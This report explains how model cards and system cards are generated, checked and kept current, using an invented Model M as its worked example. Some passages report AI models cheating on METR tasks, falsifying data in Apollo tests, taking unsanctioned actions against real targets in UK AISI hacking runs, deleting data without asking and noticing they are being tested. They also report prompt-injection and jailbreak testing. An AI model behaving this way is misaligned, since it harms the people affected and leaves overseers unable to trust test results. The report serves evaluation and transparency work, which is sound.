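# Automatically generated model cards and system cards: building them, checking them and keeping them current

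## Model cards, system cards and the case for generating them

A model card is a structured document in which a developer describes what a trained machine-learning model is for, how it scored in tests and where it tends to fail. A system card does the same for a deployed system, which includes the model and the prompts, filters, tools and safeguards around it. Developers usually publish these documents when they release a model. Buyers read them to decide whether a model suits their purpose, and auditors read them to check what the company claimed. They are often the only account outside researchers have of how a company tested a commercial model. People still write most of the text by hand. In automatic generation, a program assembles all or part of the card from test results and settings that the developer has already recorded.

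### The original proposal

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), most of them at Google, introduced the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, which proposed that every released model come with a one- to two-page record. They had in mind failures such as commercial face recognition systems not detecting the face of Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab. The public learned of such faults only after companies had deployed them, because the systems had little or no documentation of performance.

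Their template has nine sections. Model Details gives the developer's name, the date, the version and the licence. Intended Use covers the tasks and users the developer had in mind, and the uses that are out of scope. Factors lists the groups of people, instruments (such as a type of camera) and conditions across which performance might vary. Metrics gives the measures and the reasons for choosing them. Evaluation Data and Training Data describe the datasets. Quantitative Analyses gives the results for each factor separately. The card ends with Ethical Considerations and with Caveats and Recommendations.

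One of the two sample cards documents a program that detects smiles in photographs. The program is intended for light uses, such as drawing cartoon smiles on pictures, and the card rules out emotion detection. The results give error rates with confidence intervals for younger and older men and women. The program's "smiling" labels were wrong far more often for older men than for any other group, which a single accuracy figure would have hidden.

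The other sample card compares versions 1 and 5 of a classifier that scores online comments for toxicity. Version 1 performed badly on text containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", while version 5 performed much more evenly. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that developers must update the card with each release. They also conceded that a card's accuracy depends on its author's honesty, and doubted that cards could soon be standardised tightly enough to prevent misleading ones.

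Model cards spread mainly through Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and where the card is simply the README file in the model's folder. François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) report in *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* that the site now hosts over two million models, most of them with some documentation. They attribute the spread to competition, because developers choosing among hundreds of similar models passed over the ones that came without reliable information. There is little such competition among the classifiers their paper is about, which find previously unseen images of child abuse. Fewer than five are sold commercially, so buyers have little choice, and the vendors publish no cards.

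### From a README to a 200-page report

Meta formalized the system card, arguing that risk arises in the whole chain of data, model and product. *Blueprints of Trust*, by Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues at the software company Red Hat (2025), compares the model to an engine, which needs a chassis, wheels and steering to go anywhere. Meta wrote 22 plain-language cards for the systems behind Facebook and Instagram. OpenAI and Anthropic use the same name for longer, more technical documents, while Microsoft publishes "Transparency Notes" with much the same content and Google mostly keeps to the term model card. Anthropic has mixed the two terms. The changelog of its *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) lists a change from "model card" to "system card" on page 13.

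Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, shows what a current system card contains. It covers whether the model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, how far it speeds up AI research, and how well it finds and exploits software flaws. It also covers the model's answers to harmful requests and its behaviour as an agent, including its resistance to prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads). OpenAI publishes its cards as sets of web pages. Its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), issued on 7 October for an update to two existing models, has separate pages on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards), hallucinations, mental health, users under 18 and whether the models obey restrictions.

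System cards are long. The one for Claude Opus 4.7, from April 2026, runs to 232 pages, according to All Things How's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*. *Model cards...collect 'em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) reports roughly 476,000 words across 22 model and system cards and the accompanying release pages and reports. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words each, some 160 times the 191-word average for cards on Hugging Face in October 2022, according to *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024). A README mostly helps programmers use the model, while a system card presents the company's case that the release is safe enough to go ahead.

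### Snapshot, alias, harness, configuration

A score in a model card or system card means little unless the reader knows exactly what the developer tested, and describing that requires four terms.

A **snapshot** is one fixed version of a model, with an identifier that never points to anything else. The identifier often includes a date, as in the made-up name "assistant-2026-03-01".

An **alias** is a name that the provider can re-point to a newer snapshot. For example, "assistant-latest" might refer to the March version in March and a different version in June. If a developer tests the model in March and lists only the alias in the card, readers in June can't tell whether the scores apply to the model they are using.

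A **harness** is the software and settings used to run an evaluation. One of those settings is effort, which governs how much work the model puts into a task. In the first version of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 did best at "max effort" on Vending-Bench, a test in which the model runs a simulated vending business. Two days later, Anthropic corrected this to "high effort".

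A **configuration** is everything around the weights (the numbers that training fixes) that shapes behaviour. In November 2026 Anthropic released two products that differ only in configuration. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable. These safeguards include routing blocked requests to older models, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A customer whose biology question is blocked therefore gets an answer from a model that a card on Fable's weights alone would not cover.

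Even in a system card, the tested configuration can differ from the deployed one. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra safeguards it applies in production. This is a sensible way to learn how the model itself behaves, but the scores do not measure the system customers use, and readers can notice the difference only if the configuration appears next to the score.

From here on, this report uses a fictional model and developer as its example, because real companies keep the relevant records private. The developer sells access to the model, called Model M, with a system prompt (standing instructions that precede every conversation), filters and tools, so the release needs a system card as well as a model card.

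### How well developers fill cards in

The largest count of model cards, now four years old, covers all 74,970 model repositories on Hugging Face as of 1 October 2022. Liang and colleagues found a card in 32,111 of them, or 42.8%. Those models drew 90.5% of all downloads, so the models without cards were mostly ones that few people used. They also used a keyword search to identify the sections in each card. Training appeared in 74.3% of the cards, limitations in 17.4%, evaluation in 15.4% and environmental impact in 2.0%. The shares were higher for the hundred most downloaded models, at 39% for limitations and 47% for evaluation.

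A keyword search can show that a section exists but not whether it is any good. When Liang and colleagues sorted the sentences by theme, they found that only 26.9% of the evaluation sections contained results. Because most cards had no evaluation section, only about one card in 25 had one with results.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports better coverage in a sample of 100 Hugging Face cards. Over 90% covered the model's architecture and evaluation metrics, roughly 60% listed out-of-scope uses, and about 20% covered interpretability (how the model arrives at its outputs). Some of the improvement over the census may be real, but the sample was much smaller and the method was different, so the two sets of figures do not establish a trend.

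The most recent evidence on safety results is a review that the research firm SemiAnalysis published in October 2026. It covers 857 models that nine Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The Indian Express reported that 31 releases (3.6%) had a published safety result that the reviewers could match to the specific model, and nine (1.1%) had one at or before launch. The reviewers found no safety disclosure at all for 813 models. The press reports don't explain why the remaining 13 fall into neither group.

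The reviewers counted only a figure or a substantive finding on something like harmful output, jailbreak resistance, privacy or dangerous capabilities, not a general statement that the company had tested the model. They also did not extend a main model's results to its other sizes and versions, according to the Arabic-language news site Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026). This lowers the percentage, so a firm that documents its flagship thoroughly and then releases nine smaller versions without results would count as one in ten. SemiAnalysis warned against ranking the companies by their percentages because companies name and count versions differently.

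The review also measures only what companies published. They may have run tests and kept the results private, and there is some reason to think that unpublished or unattributed results exist. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, CAICT, a Chinese state-affiliated institute, tested 15 models from three companies in 2025 and found serious safety problems, but anonymised most of what it reported. The anonymised results cannot be added to any model's card.

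SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers, so the 3.6% does not show that Chinese firms disclose less. Large American companies publish cards for major launches, though some began only recently. Campsie and colleagues note that Grok 4.6, released this year, was xAI's first Grok model with an extensive card. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which covers safety practice more broadly, gave failing grades to one company each from the United States (xAI), China (DeepSeek) and Europe (Mistral).

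### Why developers want to generate cards

The plainest reason to generate model cards is the time it takes to write them by hand. Liang and colleagues had a Hugging Face employee write detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and each took about 40 minutes. At that rate, writing cards for the 42,859 undocumented repositories of 2022 would have taken one person about 28,600 hours, or fourteen years of full-time work, and the site has grown more than twentyfold since. It is uncertain whether better cards increase downloads. Weekly downloads rose by 29% for the second batch of 16 models, while those of a comparison group did not change significantly. The first batch of 26 showed no clear effect, possibly because the following weeks included the Thanksgiving holiday.

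Large companies are under pressure to write system cards quickly because they release models so often. In a single week around the start of September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all released new models. Anthropic published further system cards on 22 September and in November. Writing at that speed leads to mistakes like those recorded in the cards' changelogs. Four days after its first round of corrections to the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic changed a benchmark score from 70.7% to 70.6%. In the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it had put the wrong model's name on figures in three sections. A program that copies the score and the model's name from a stored result avoids these mistakes, but it will reproduce any error in the stored result, and a language model that writes the surrounding prose adds errors of its own.

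Inconsistent formats are another problem. Sidhpurwala and colleagues write that each company structures its cards differently, which confuses anyone comparing products, and that the content depends heavily on people writing it. They want machine-readable content. Campsie and colleagues ran into the same problem in practice, with companies reporting the same benchmark using different reasoning efforts, subsets of tasks or supporting software. Automation inside one company won't fix these differences unless companies also agree on which fields to report.

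Generating model cards automatically is not entirely new. By 2021, developers could use the open-source Model Card Toolkit to produce cards as a step in their production process, according to *Providing Assurance and Scrutability on Shared Data and Machine Learning Models* (2021). Tools also wrote most of the environmental impact sections on Hugging Face years ago. Of the 639 that Liang and colleagues found, 542 came word for word from the templates of two model-building tools that track carbon emissions. The share of cards with that section was rising, while the shares for most other sections were falling. So tools do get fields filled, at least the fields they can measure. But Hugging Face's user study had found that the hardest sections to write were limitations and uses, which tools cannot measure.

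Generation could address two problems, though not equally well. The first is missing documents. A generator helps when the facts exist but nobody has had time to write them up, which is probably true of much of Hugging Face. It cannot supply the result of a test that nobody ran, and it does not help when a company ran the test but chose not to publish the result. It is unknown which of these reasons explains the 813 Chinese releases.

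The case for generating cards is better when the problem is outdated documents. Companies already reuse a great deal of text from card to card. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, from December 2025, describes the safety measures for GPT-5.2 as largely the same as those in two earlier cards, so a reader has to combine three documents to learn what applies. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards at length, found no meaningful difference between the training section of Anthropic's newest card and earlier versions. A template handles this repetition easily. The risk is that someone carries over a sentence that is no longer true. A program can catch that only if it can compare the sentence with a current record of the system, and the developer has to have made that record, including for small changes to the deployed system that no one announces.

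## Recording evaluation results so that a card can be built from them

Leaderboards and many cards report only the model's name, the benchmark's name and the score. A program that builds a card from these may mislead the reader even when it copies the score correctly, because the same model can get very different scores on the same benchmark depending on how the tester ran the model and counted the answers. Two tests of OpenAI models in 2026 show how large the difference can be.

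### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people needed, so a score of 60% does not mean that the model solved 60% of the games. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% under the Standard harness and 99.9% under the Provider Adapter harness.

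Under the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
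| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores also come from different effort settings, max for the 62.7% and high for the 99.9%. Effort hardly affected scores under the Provider Adapter but affected them a great deal under the Standard harness, where more effort did not always help. Astra did worse there at low effort than at none. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $18,800 against $26,100.

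OpenAI had already found the same effect in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in this result, because it sells both features and recommends that people compare models with them switched on. But ARC Prize's own runs of Astra suggest the same effect.

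Both of Astra's scores are correct. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models under the same minimal conditions, and the Provider Adapter to see what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. A system card for a product that keeps the model's reasoning should give the Provider Adapter score, but a buyer comparing two vendors needs the Standard score.

Benchmark scores can mislead when they are reported without the harness that produced them. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article by the technology news site TNW, traces a widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, the latter from the Standard harness. TNW had made the same comparison in its own launch coverage. A card generator that stored only the model, benchmark and score would have no way to avoid this mistake.

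### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR is a nonprofit that measures how well AI models carry out long tasks. Its main measure, the 50% time horizon, is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time, not how long the model can keep running (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*).

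METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested on its usual agent harness. METR normally counts attempts that involve cheating as failures, which put Sol's time horizon at about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond the range METR's tasks can measure reliably. Discarding them removed the data for some of the longest tasks and gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, as R&D World reported. METR considers none of the three estimates robust.

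All three calculations used the same model, tasks and answers, and differed only in the counting rule. So a record has to include that rule and the tester's view of whether the result is usable. A card that gave Sol's time horizon as 11.3 hours would follow METR's standard practice but leave out METR's conclusion.

The record should also state the terms on which an outside tester published. METR, for example, disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. The approval probably did little harm here, since the post is not flattering to OpenAI, but a reader may still want to know about it.

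### Every Eval Ever: a shared format for results

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common format that stores each test run as one JSON file, a text file that programs can read. Its example of the problem is LLaMA 65B, which scored 63.7 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, under one evaluation harness and 48.8 under another. The format has five blocks and was designed with feedback from about 150 researchers.

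The source block records who produced the result and whether they ran the test or copied the number from a paper or leaderboard. It also records whether the tester was the model's developer or an independent party, so a card generator can separate a company's own claims from outside findings.

The model block gives the developer, the model's name and how the tester accessed the model, either through a company's online service or through local software. The access method matters because the same weights can produce different outputs on different servers. The format calls for the exact name that the service uses, but some of those names have no date. A developer building a card from the record therefore has to make sure that the name identifies a specific snapshot and is not an alias.

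The configuration block records the settings that affected the answers, such as temperature (how much randomness goes into choosing each word) and the maximum answer length. For agents, it can also record the tools, the sandbox and the limits on a run. If the tester doesn't know a setting, the format shows it as missing instead of filling in a default.

The results block has one entry per metric, with the score, the scale, the uncertainty and the direction (whether higher or lower is better). A score of 0.31 is good on a toxicity measure, where lower is better, but poor on a coding test. The metric's definition also matters. For example, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, is e^(L/N), where L is the model's total prediction error and N is the length of the text. Some testers count N in tokens (the word fragments that models process) and others in words. For Llama-2-7B,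 the same L gives a perplexity of 5.47 when N is in tokens and 8.79 when it is in words.

The fifth block is an optional companion file with one row for each question, holding the prompt, the answer and the score. Batzner and colleagues showed its value by rerunning three models on 14 benchmarks from HELM, a widely used harness, and comparing the answers with the official ones. The comparison exposed faults that would not show in an average score. On one benchmark, the two runs had the same 1,000 question numbers but no questions in common, because a software library had changed the order of the rows from which the harness drew its sample. On another, the official run of a model called Pythia consisted of empty answers, because each answer had begun with a line break, which the harness treated as the signal to stop.

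The project supplies programs that convert logs from HELM and two other common harnesses into these files, so developers don't have to fill them in by hand. Nobody can edit a record once the database has accepted it. To correct a mistake, a contributor adds a new record and links the old one to it, and a withdrawn record stays in place with a flag. An evidence link (a pointer from a statement in a card to the record that supports it) therefore keeps leading to the record that the card's writer used.

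The format's main weakness is that it accepts incomplete records. Batzner and colleagues chose this because a stricter format would exclude most existing results, but a valid record can still be a poor basis for a card. The configuration block is optional, and across the 31 reporting formats in the database, temperature and maximum length appeared in 23% of rows on average. The field lists also don't include an entry for how to count cheating. METR's rule would have to go into an open field for additional details, where a program could find it only if everyone labelled it the same way.

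### Evaluation Cards: from records to something readable

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026, *EVALUATION CARDS*) built a system that turns evaluation records into web pages on individual models and benchmarks. It runs every day and combines three sources: the Every Eval Ever database, public catalogues of models, and benchmark descriptions written by a language model from papers and code repositories.

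Ingestion breaks each record into one row per model, benchmark and metric. For example, one HELM record for GPT-4o holds scores on five benchmarks and a mean of 0.634. The system makes six rows and marks the mean as a summary so that nobody later averages it in as a sixth benchmark.

**Name matching** is needed because "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4" can all refer to the same model. The system first looks for the exact name in a table of known names. If that fails, it ignores capitals and punctuation, then removes any ending on a short list, such as those that mark a compressed version of a model. It keeps any name that still has no match and passes it to a person for review.

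Reuel and colleagues checked random samples of the matches by hand and found 98.3% correct for models, 86.7% for metrics and 77.4% for benchmarks. They had refined the rules on the same database, so the rules would probably match names from elsewhere less accurately. Wrongly merging two benchmarks makes their scores appear to conflict, while splitting one benchmark in two hides that two parties tested the same thing.

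Even correct matching can cause problems for a card. The system files the dated snapshot of GPT-4o under "GPT-4o", with the date in a separate field, and groups compressed versions with the original. This makes the results easier to browse, but a generator writing a card on one snapshot has to select by the date and the exact original name, or it will mix in scores from other versions.

**The hierarchy** gives each score an address with up to five levels:

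- family, a group of related benchmarks
- composite, a published bundle such as an index
- benchmark
- split, a part of the benchmark such as algebra
- metric

The claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, refers to its accuracy on the "advanced-math" part of a version called MATH-500, as reported by the company Artificial Analysis. But the hierarchy has no level for the harness, so Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% would have the same position in it, and only the settings stored with each score would distinguish them.

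**The four signals** tell the reader what is missing or doubtful.

- *Reproducibility* checks whether the record gives the temperature and the maximum answer length. For agents it also requires the harness, the plan and the limits of the run. The system flags the result if any of these is missing.
- *Completeness* measures how much of a 28-field description exists for each benchmark. A field scores 1 if someone has filled it in, 0 if not, and a fraction if only some of its parts are present. The signal is the average of the 28.
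- *Provenance* gives who reported the score, whether anyone else reported it too, and which risks the benchmark relates to.
- *Comparability* looks at scores for the same model on the same benchmark and metric, from different setups or different testers. It raises a flag if (highest score − lowest score) ÷ (length of the scale) is more than 0.05.

Astra's two scores differ by 0.372 on this last measure, so the system would flag them. The formula doesn't work for METR's time horizons, because a scale in hours has no upper limit. The formula is also too coarse for rare failures. A fourfold rise in the share of harmful answers, from 1.2% to 4.8%, would raise no flag because the difference is only 0.036.

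### What the audit found

Reuel and colleagues then used the system to audit public reporting as of 4 June 2026, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, with results from 30 organisations. The paper gives the number of results as 101,843 in the abstract and 101,955 everywhere else, and the number of practitioner interviews as ten in some places and twelve in others. The higher figures are probably right, because the larger count of results matches the detailed findings and the list of participants has twelve entries. The discrepancies don't affect the percentages that follow.

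The audit found that 96.5% of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one of the settings that the reproducibility signal requires. Maximum answer length was missing from 95.6% and temperature from 93.9%. For agent benchmarks, the plan and the limits of the run were always missing. In 180 cases where both outside testers and developers had reported results for the same model and benchmark, outside testers gave 16.6% of the basic settings on average and developers gave none.

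These figures cover only what reached the database. If a developer reported the temperature in a PDF and the collection program missed it, the audit counts it as absent. Developers may also keep full logs that an internal generator could use. The audit therefore shows that outsiders can rarely build a good card from public results, but not how well developers could do.

The median completeness is only 10.7%, mostly because the database has descriptions for just 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Among the benchmarks on which GPT-5 has results, those with a description scored 93% for completeness and the rest 11%. The median is therefore a poor guide to the quality of the descriptions that exist.

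The audit also found that only one party had reported the result for 98.2% of the 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark. Where several organisations had scored the same metric, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in 94 of 181 groups. For example, Hugging Face reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, while Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. The paper's much lower disagreement rate, 7.2%, is a share of all pairs with more than one reporter, which probably include many where the reporters had no metric in common. A card generator that finds one score for a model on a benchmark has usually found the only one reported, so it cannot tell whether a second tester would agree.

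Reuel and colleagues warn that developers could present a high completeness score as proof of good testing, but the score shows only that someone has filled in the fields.

### Dangerous capabilities and short summaries

General formats like these record the same kinds of information for every benchmark. Tests of whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon need more explanation, because the reader has to judge whether the testers tried hard enough to draw the ability out of the model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), by McCaslin and colleagues, is a reporting standard for these tests, with 28 criteria in six categories and examples of good reporting. Developers can use it as a checklist when writing a report, and outsiders can use it to grade one. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) used it to grade three reports that developers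 had published in spring 2025.

According to that paper, several developers already share many details of their tests with government AI safety institutes. STREAM can show when a public report leaves out such details.

*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, makes the report shorter. (EvalCards and Evaluation Cards are separate projects.) An EvalCard is a brief summary displayed wherever people get the model. It lists the kinds of input and the languages that the developer tested, which may be fewer than the model supports. It gives a benchmark, a metric and a score for each ability, and has a separate table for safety. Dhar and colleagues also ask for a zero-shot score, measured with no worked examples in the prompt, so that readers can compare models on equal terms.

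In the sample EvalCard for OLMo 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, only three of the nine capability results are zero-shot. The others use between three and 15 worked examples in the prompt. The safety table gives a single score, 80.6, for six datasets combined, so a reader cannot tell whether the model did badly on one of them. An EvalCard is easy to read and would be easy to generate, but it leaves out too much to serve as the underlying record. Developers would do better to store the full record and generate the short summary from it.

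### Model M's evaluation record

The card for Model M, the invented release, needs at least one result. Suppose the developer sends the deployed system 1,000 harmful requests and it gives a harmful answer to 12 of them. The record below follows the blocks of Every Eval Ever and adds the items that the Astra and Sol cases showed to be necessary. All its values are invented.

| Item | Model M (invented) |
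|---|---|
| Record identifier | eval-m-001 |
| Tester | The developer's own safety team |
| Outside replication | None |
| Model | Snapshot model-m-001, through the developer's own service |
| Configuration | As deployed, with system prompt, filters and tools; identifier config-m-001 |
| Harness | In-house, version 1.4 |
| Date of run | 2 September 2026 |
| Test set | 1,000 harmful requests in English, in-house, version 1 |
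| Format | One request, one answer, no follow-up |
| Settings | Temperature 1.0, at most 4,000 tokens, default reasoning effort |
| Grading | A grading model with a fixed snapshot and prompt; a person checked the answers it marked harmful |
| Failed or empty answers | None; the rule is to rerun the request and never to count a blank as harmless |
| Metric | Share of answers judged harmful, from 0 to 1, lower is better |
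| Result | 12 of 1,000, or 0.012 |
| Uncertainty | 95% interval from 0.007 to 0.021 (Wilson method) |
| Individual answers | Companion file with 1,000 rows, restricted access |

The rule on empty answers guards against the fault in the Pythia run, where blank answers lowered the model's score. In a safety test, blank answers would improve the result, because an empty answer contains nothing harmful.

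The interval shows how far the 1.2% could be off through chance alone. The Wilson method calculates it from the observed share p, the number of requests n and a constant z, which is 1.96 for a 95% interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.012 and n = 1,000, the Wilson interval is 0.7% to 2.1%. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z × √(p(1−p)/n), gives 0.5% to 1.9% and is unreliable when failures are very rare. If Model M had given no harmful answers, the simpler formula would give 0% to 0%, wrongly implying that the system had been proved never to fail. The Wilson interval would be 0% to 0.4%.

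Neither formula accounts for grading mistakes. The person checked only the answers that the grading model had marked as harmful, which catches false alarms but not harmful answers that the grading model missed. If it missed four, the true count is 16 and the rate is 1.6%. The developer could estimate the number of misses by having someone read a random sample of the other 988 answers, and the record would then need a field for the result.

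The record gives the temperature and the maximum length, so it would pass the basic reproducibility check in Evaluation Cards, but nobody outside the company could repeat the test because the requests are private. The card should state that the developer ran the test and that no one has replicated it. It should also limit the claim to single requests in English, since the test did not cover other languages or users who keep pressing after a refusal. If the developer later removes faulty requests from the test set, readers can tell from the version number that the 1.2% came from the old set.

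## Recording red-team findings and the system's configuration

The safety test in Model M's record used 1,000 fixed requests and counted the harmful answers. Red-teamers instead try to make the system misbehave, and they change their approach when an attempt fails. A red-team finding documents an attempt that worked, which proves that the system can fail in that way, but it doesn't show how often unless the testers also counted the attempts that didn't work.

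The run count also has to be for the model the card describes. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran one hacking exercise 122 times across several models. In ten of those runs, an AI agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet. That is 8.2% of runs, but the rate combines several models. Those ten runs included 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. A card for Sol could report that the failure happened, but any rate it gave would have to be based on the number of runs that involved Sol.

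The rate measured for a single model still depends on the instructions it was given. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a UK AISI test of Astra in simulated hacking challenges. When the task description did not mention whether internet use was allowed, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When the description ruled out internet use more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 (0.4%). A card that gave only the second figure would be accurate but would mislead readers about how Astra behaves under less explicit instructions.

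Finding rare failures takes many attempts. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in a simulated research task in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, it would have had about an 84% chance of seeing no falsification.

Testers also mostly find the problems they were asked to look for. According to *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), the type of harm named in the testers' instructions changes the results about as much as the choice of model does. If a team reports few problems with financial fraud, for example, the reason may be that nobody asked it to test for fraud.

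### The fields of a finding

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 forms that AI companies, security agencies and incident databases use to collect reports of AI flaws. The forms had between seven and 53 fields. Most asked only for the model's name or left the other details to open text boxes. Developers said they also need the version, how the person reached the model (such as through a website or another company's product) and the location, because laws differ.

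Long forms discourage outsiders from reporting, but a developer recording its own tests can fill in more. Each finding needs:

- an identifier, so that the card can link to it
- the category of harm
- the severity, on a written scale
- the number of attempts and successes, and what counts as one attempt
- the snapshot and the configuration
- whether the safeguards were on or off, and whether the surroundings were real or simulated
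- who found it, with their instructions, time and access
- the mitigation, meaning whatever the developer changed in response
- the retest, with its own attempts and successes

The category should show whether a user sought the harm or the model exceeded its instructions by itself, because the two need different fixes. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* treats them as separate risks. The category should also show whether anyone has been harmed. Longpre and colleagues use "incident" for an event that caused harm and "hazard" for conditions that might lead to one.

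OpenAI grades the severity of Astra's misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 is behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. In a simulation of 54,218 past coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above and Sol received 73. The comparison is useful because the card defines level 3. The scale covers models overstepping, so a developer would need another one for harmful answers.

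The definition of an attempt matters because companies often report success over several attempts. The security company Gray Swan attacked Astra with prompt injections, and the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for Sol. A reader who mistook 8.5% for the success rate of a single attempt would think Astra much more vulnerable than it is.

A low rate of misbehaviour is weaker evidence when testers had little time or access. Apollo had three days with Astra and could see the model's reasoning for only two of them. It also found that Astra often expressed awareness of being tested. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model either way. A card that said only "tested by Apollo Research" would omit that conclusion.

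In the retest, testers should try new attacks as well as the ones that worked before, because the fix may block only the old ones. OpenAI reran known attacks on Astra and also did new rounds of automated red-teaming. Half the prompts in its fixed set of jailbreaks came from an attacking program that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training.

### Hazard identifiers

In software security, a publicly known vulnerability gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, made up of the year and a serial number, so the vendor, its customers and their security tools can all refer to the same flaw. Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose the same for AI safety. In an identifier such as ASH-2025-0023, ASH stands for AI Safety Hazard, 2025 is the year of discovery and 0023 is a running number. The system card would list the hazards fixed in the current version next to any CVEs.

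The worked example is a fictional health chatbot that gives dangerously wrong medical advice when users phrase their questions in a certain way. The safety team assigns the problem the identifier ASH-2025-0142, and the engineers make a filter more sensitive and add a line to the system prompt. Version 1.3 of the card has a changelog linking the hazard to the revised parts of the card, so a customer who approved version 1.2 can see what changed and why.

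Unlike CVEs, these hazard identifiers have no central body to assign them, so Sidhpurwala and colleagues would let each company assign its own. They admit that this could lead to overlapping identifiers and confusion, but think it better than having no identifiers. The format has no place for the company's name, so two companies could use ASH-2026-0001 for unrelated hazards. Adding the name would fix that, but one flaw could still get several numbers, because some flaws affect many companies' models and Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors.

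The other weakness is that the chatbot's changelog gives no failure counts from before or after the fix, so a reader can't tell whether the hazard is gone or just rarer. This matters because a new filter or system prompt line usually makes a failure less frequent, whereas a software patch often removes a flaw completely. The identifier should therefore lead to a finding that includes a retest.

### The configuration record

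A finding or a score applies to one configuration, so the developer needs a record of each configuration it tests or deploys. This example record is for Model M, and all its values are invented.

| Field | Model M (invented) |
|---|---|
| Identifier | config-m-001, fixed on 31 August 2026 |
| Snapshot | model-m-001 |
| System prompt | Version 4, with a hash (a code computed from the text, which changes if the text does) |
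| Classifiers | Input filter 2.1 and output filter 2.3, with their thresholds |
| Tools and permissions | Web search, read-only |
| Approval rules | None; no tool can buy, send or delete anything |
| Routing | All requests go to model-m-001; no fallback model |
| Reasoning effort | Default (medium) |
| Other settings | Temperature 1.0, at most 4,000 tokens |
| Numerical precision | 16-bit |
| Serving software | In-house, version 3.2 |
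| Stored data | Conversation cache, cleared after 24 hours |
| Access channel | The developer's own service, all regions |

Numerical precision is the number of bits used to store each weight. Providers sometimes lower it to save memory, which can change the model's answers.

Details such as what data a system stores rarely affect a benchmark score but can explain an incident. Sidhpurwala and colleagues point out that most system cards focus on the model and leave out the servers, caches and data connections around it. If private text leaks, the cause may be a cache that kept it too long. In an assistant that searches a company's documents, the permissions on the document database often matter more than the choice of model.

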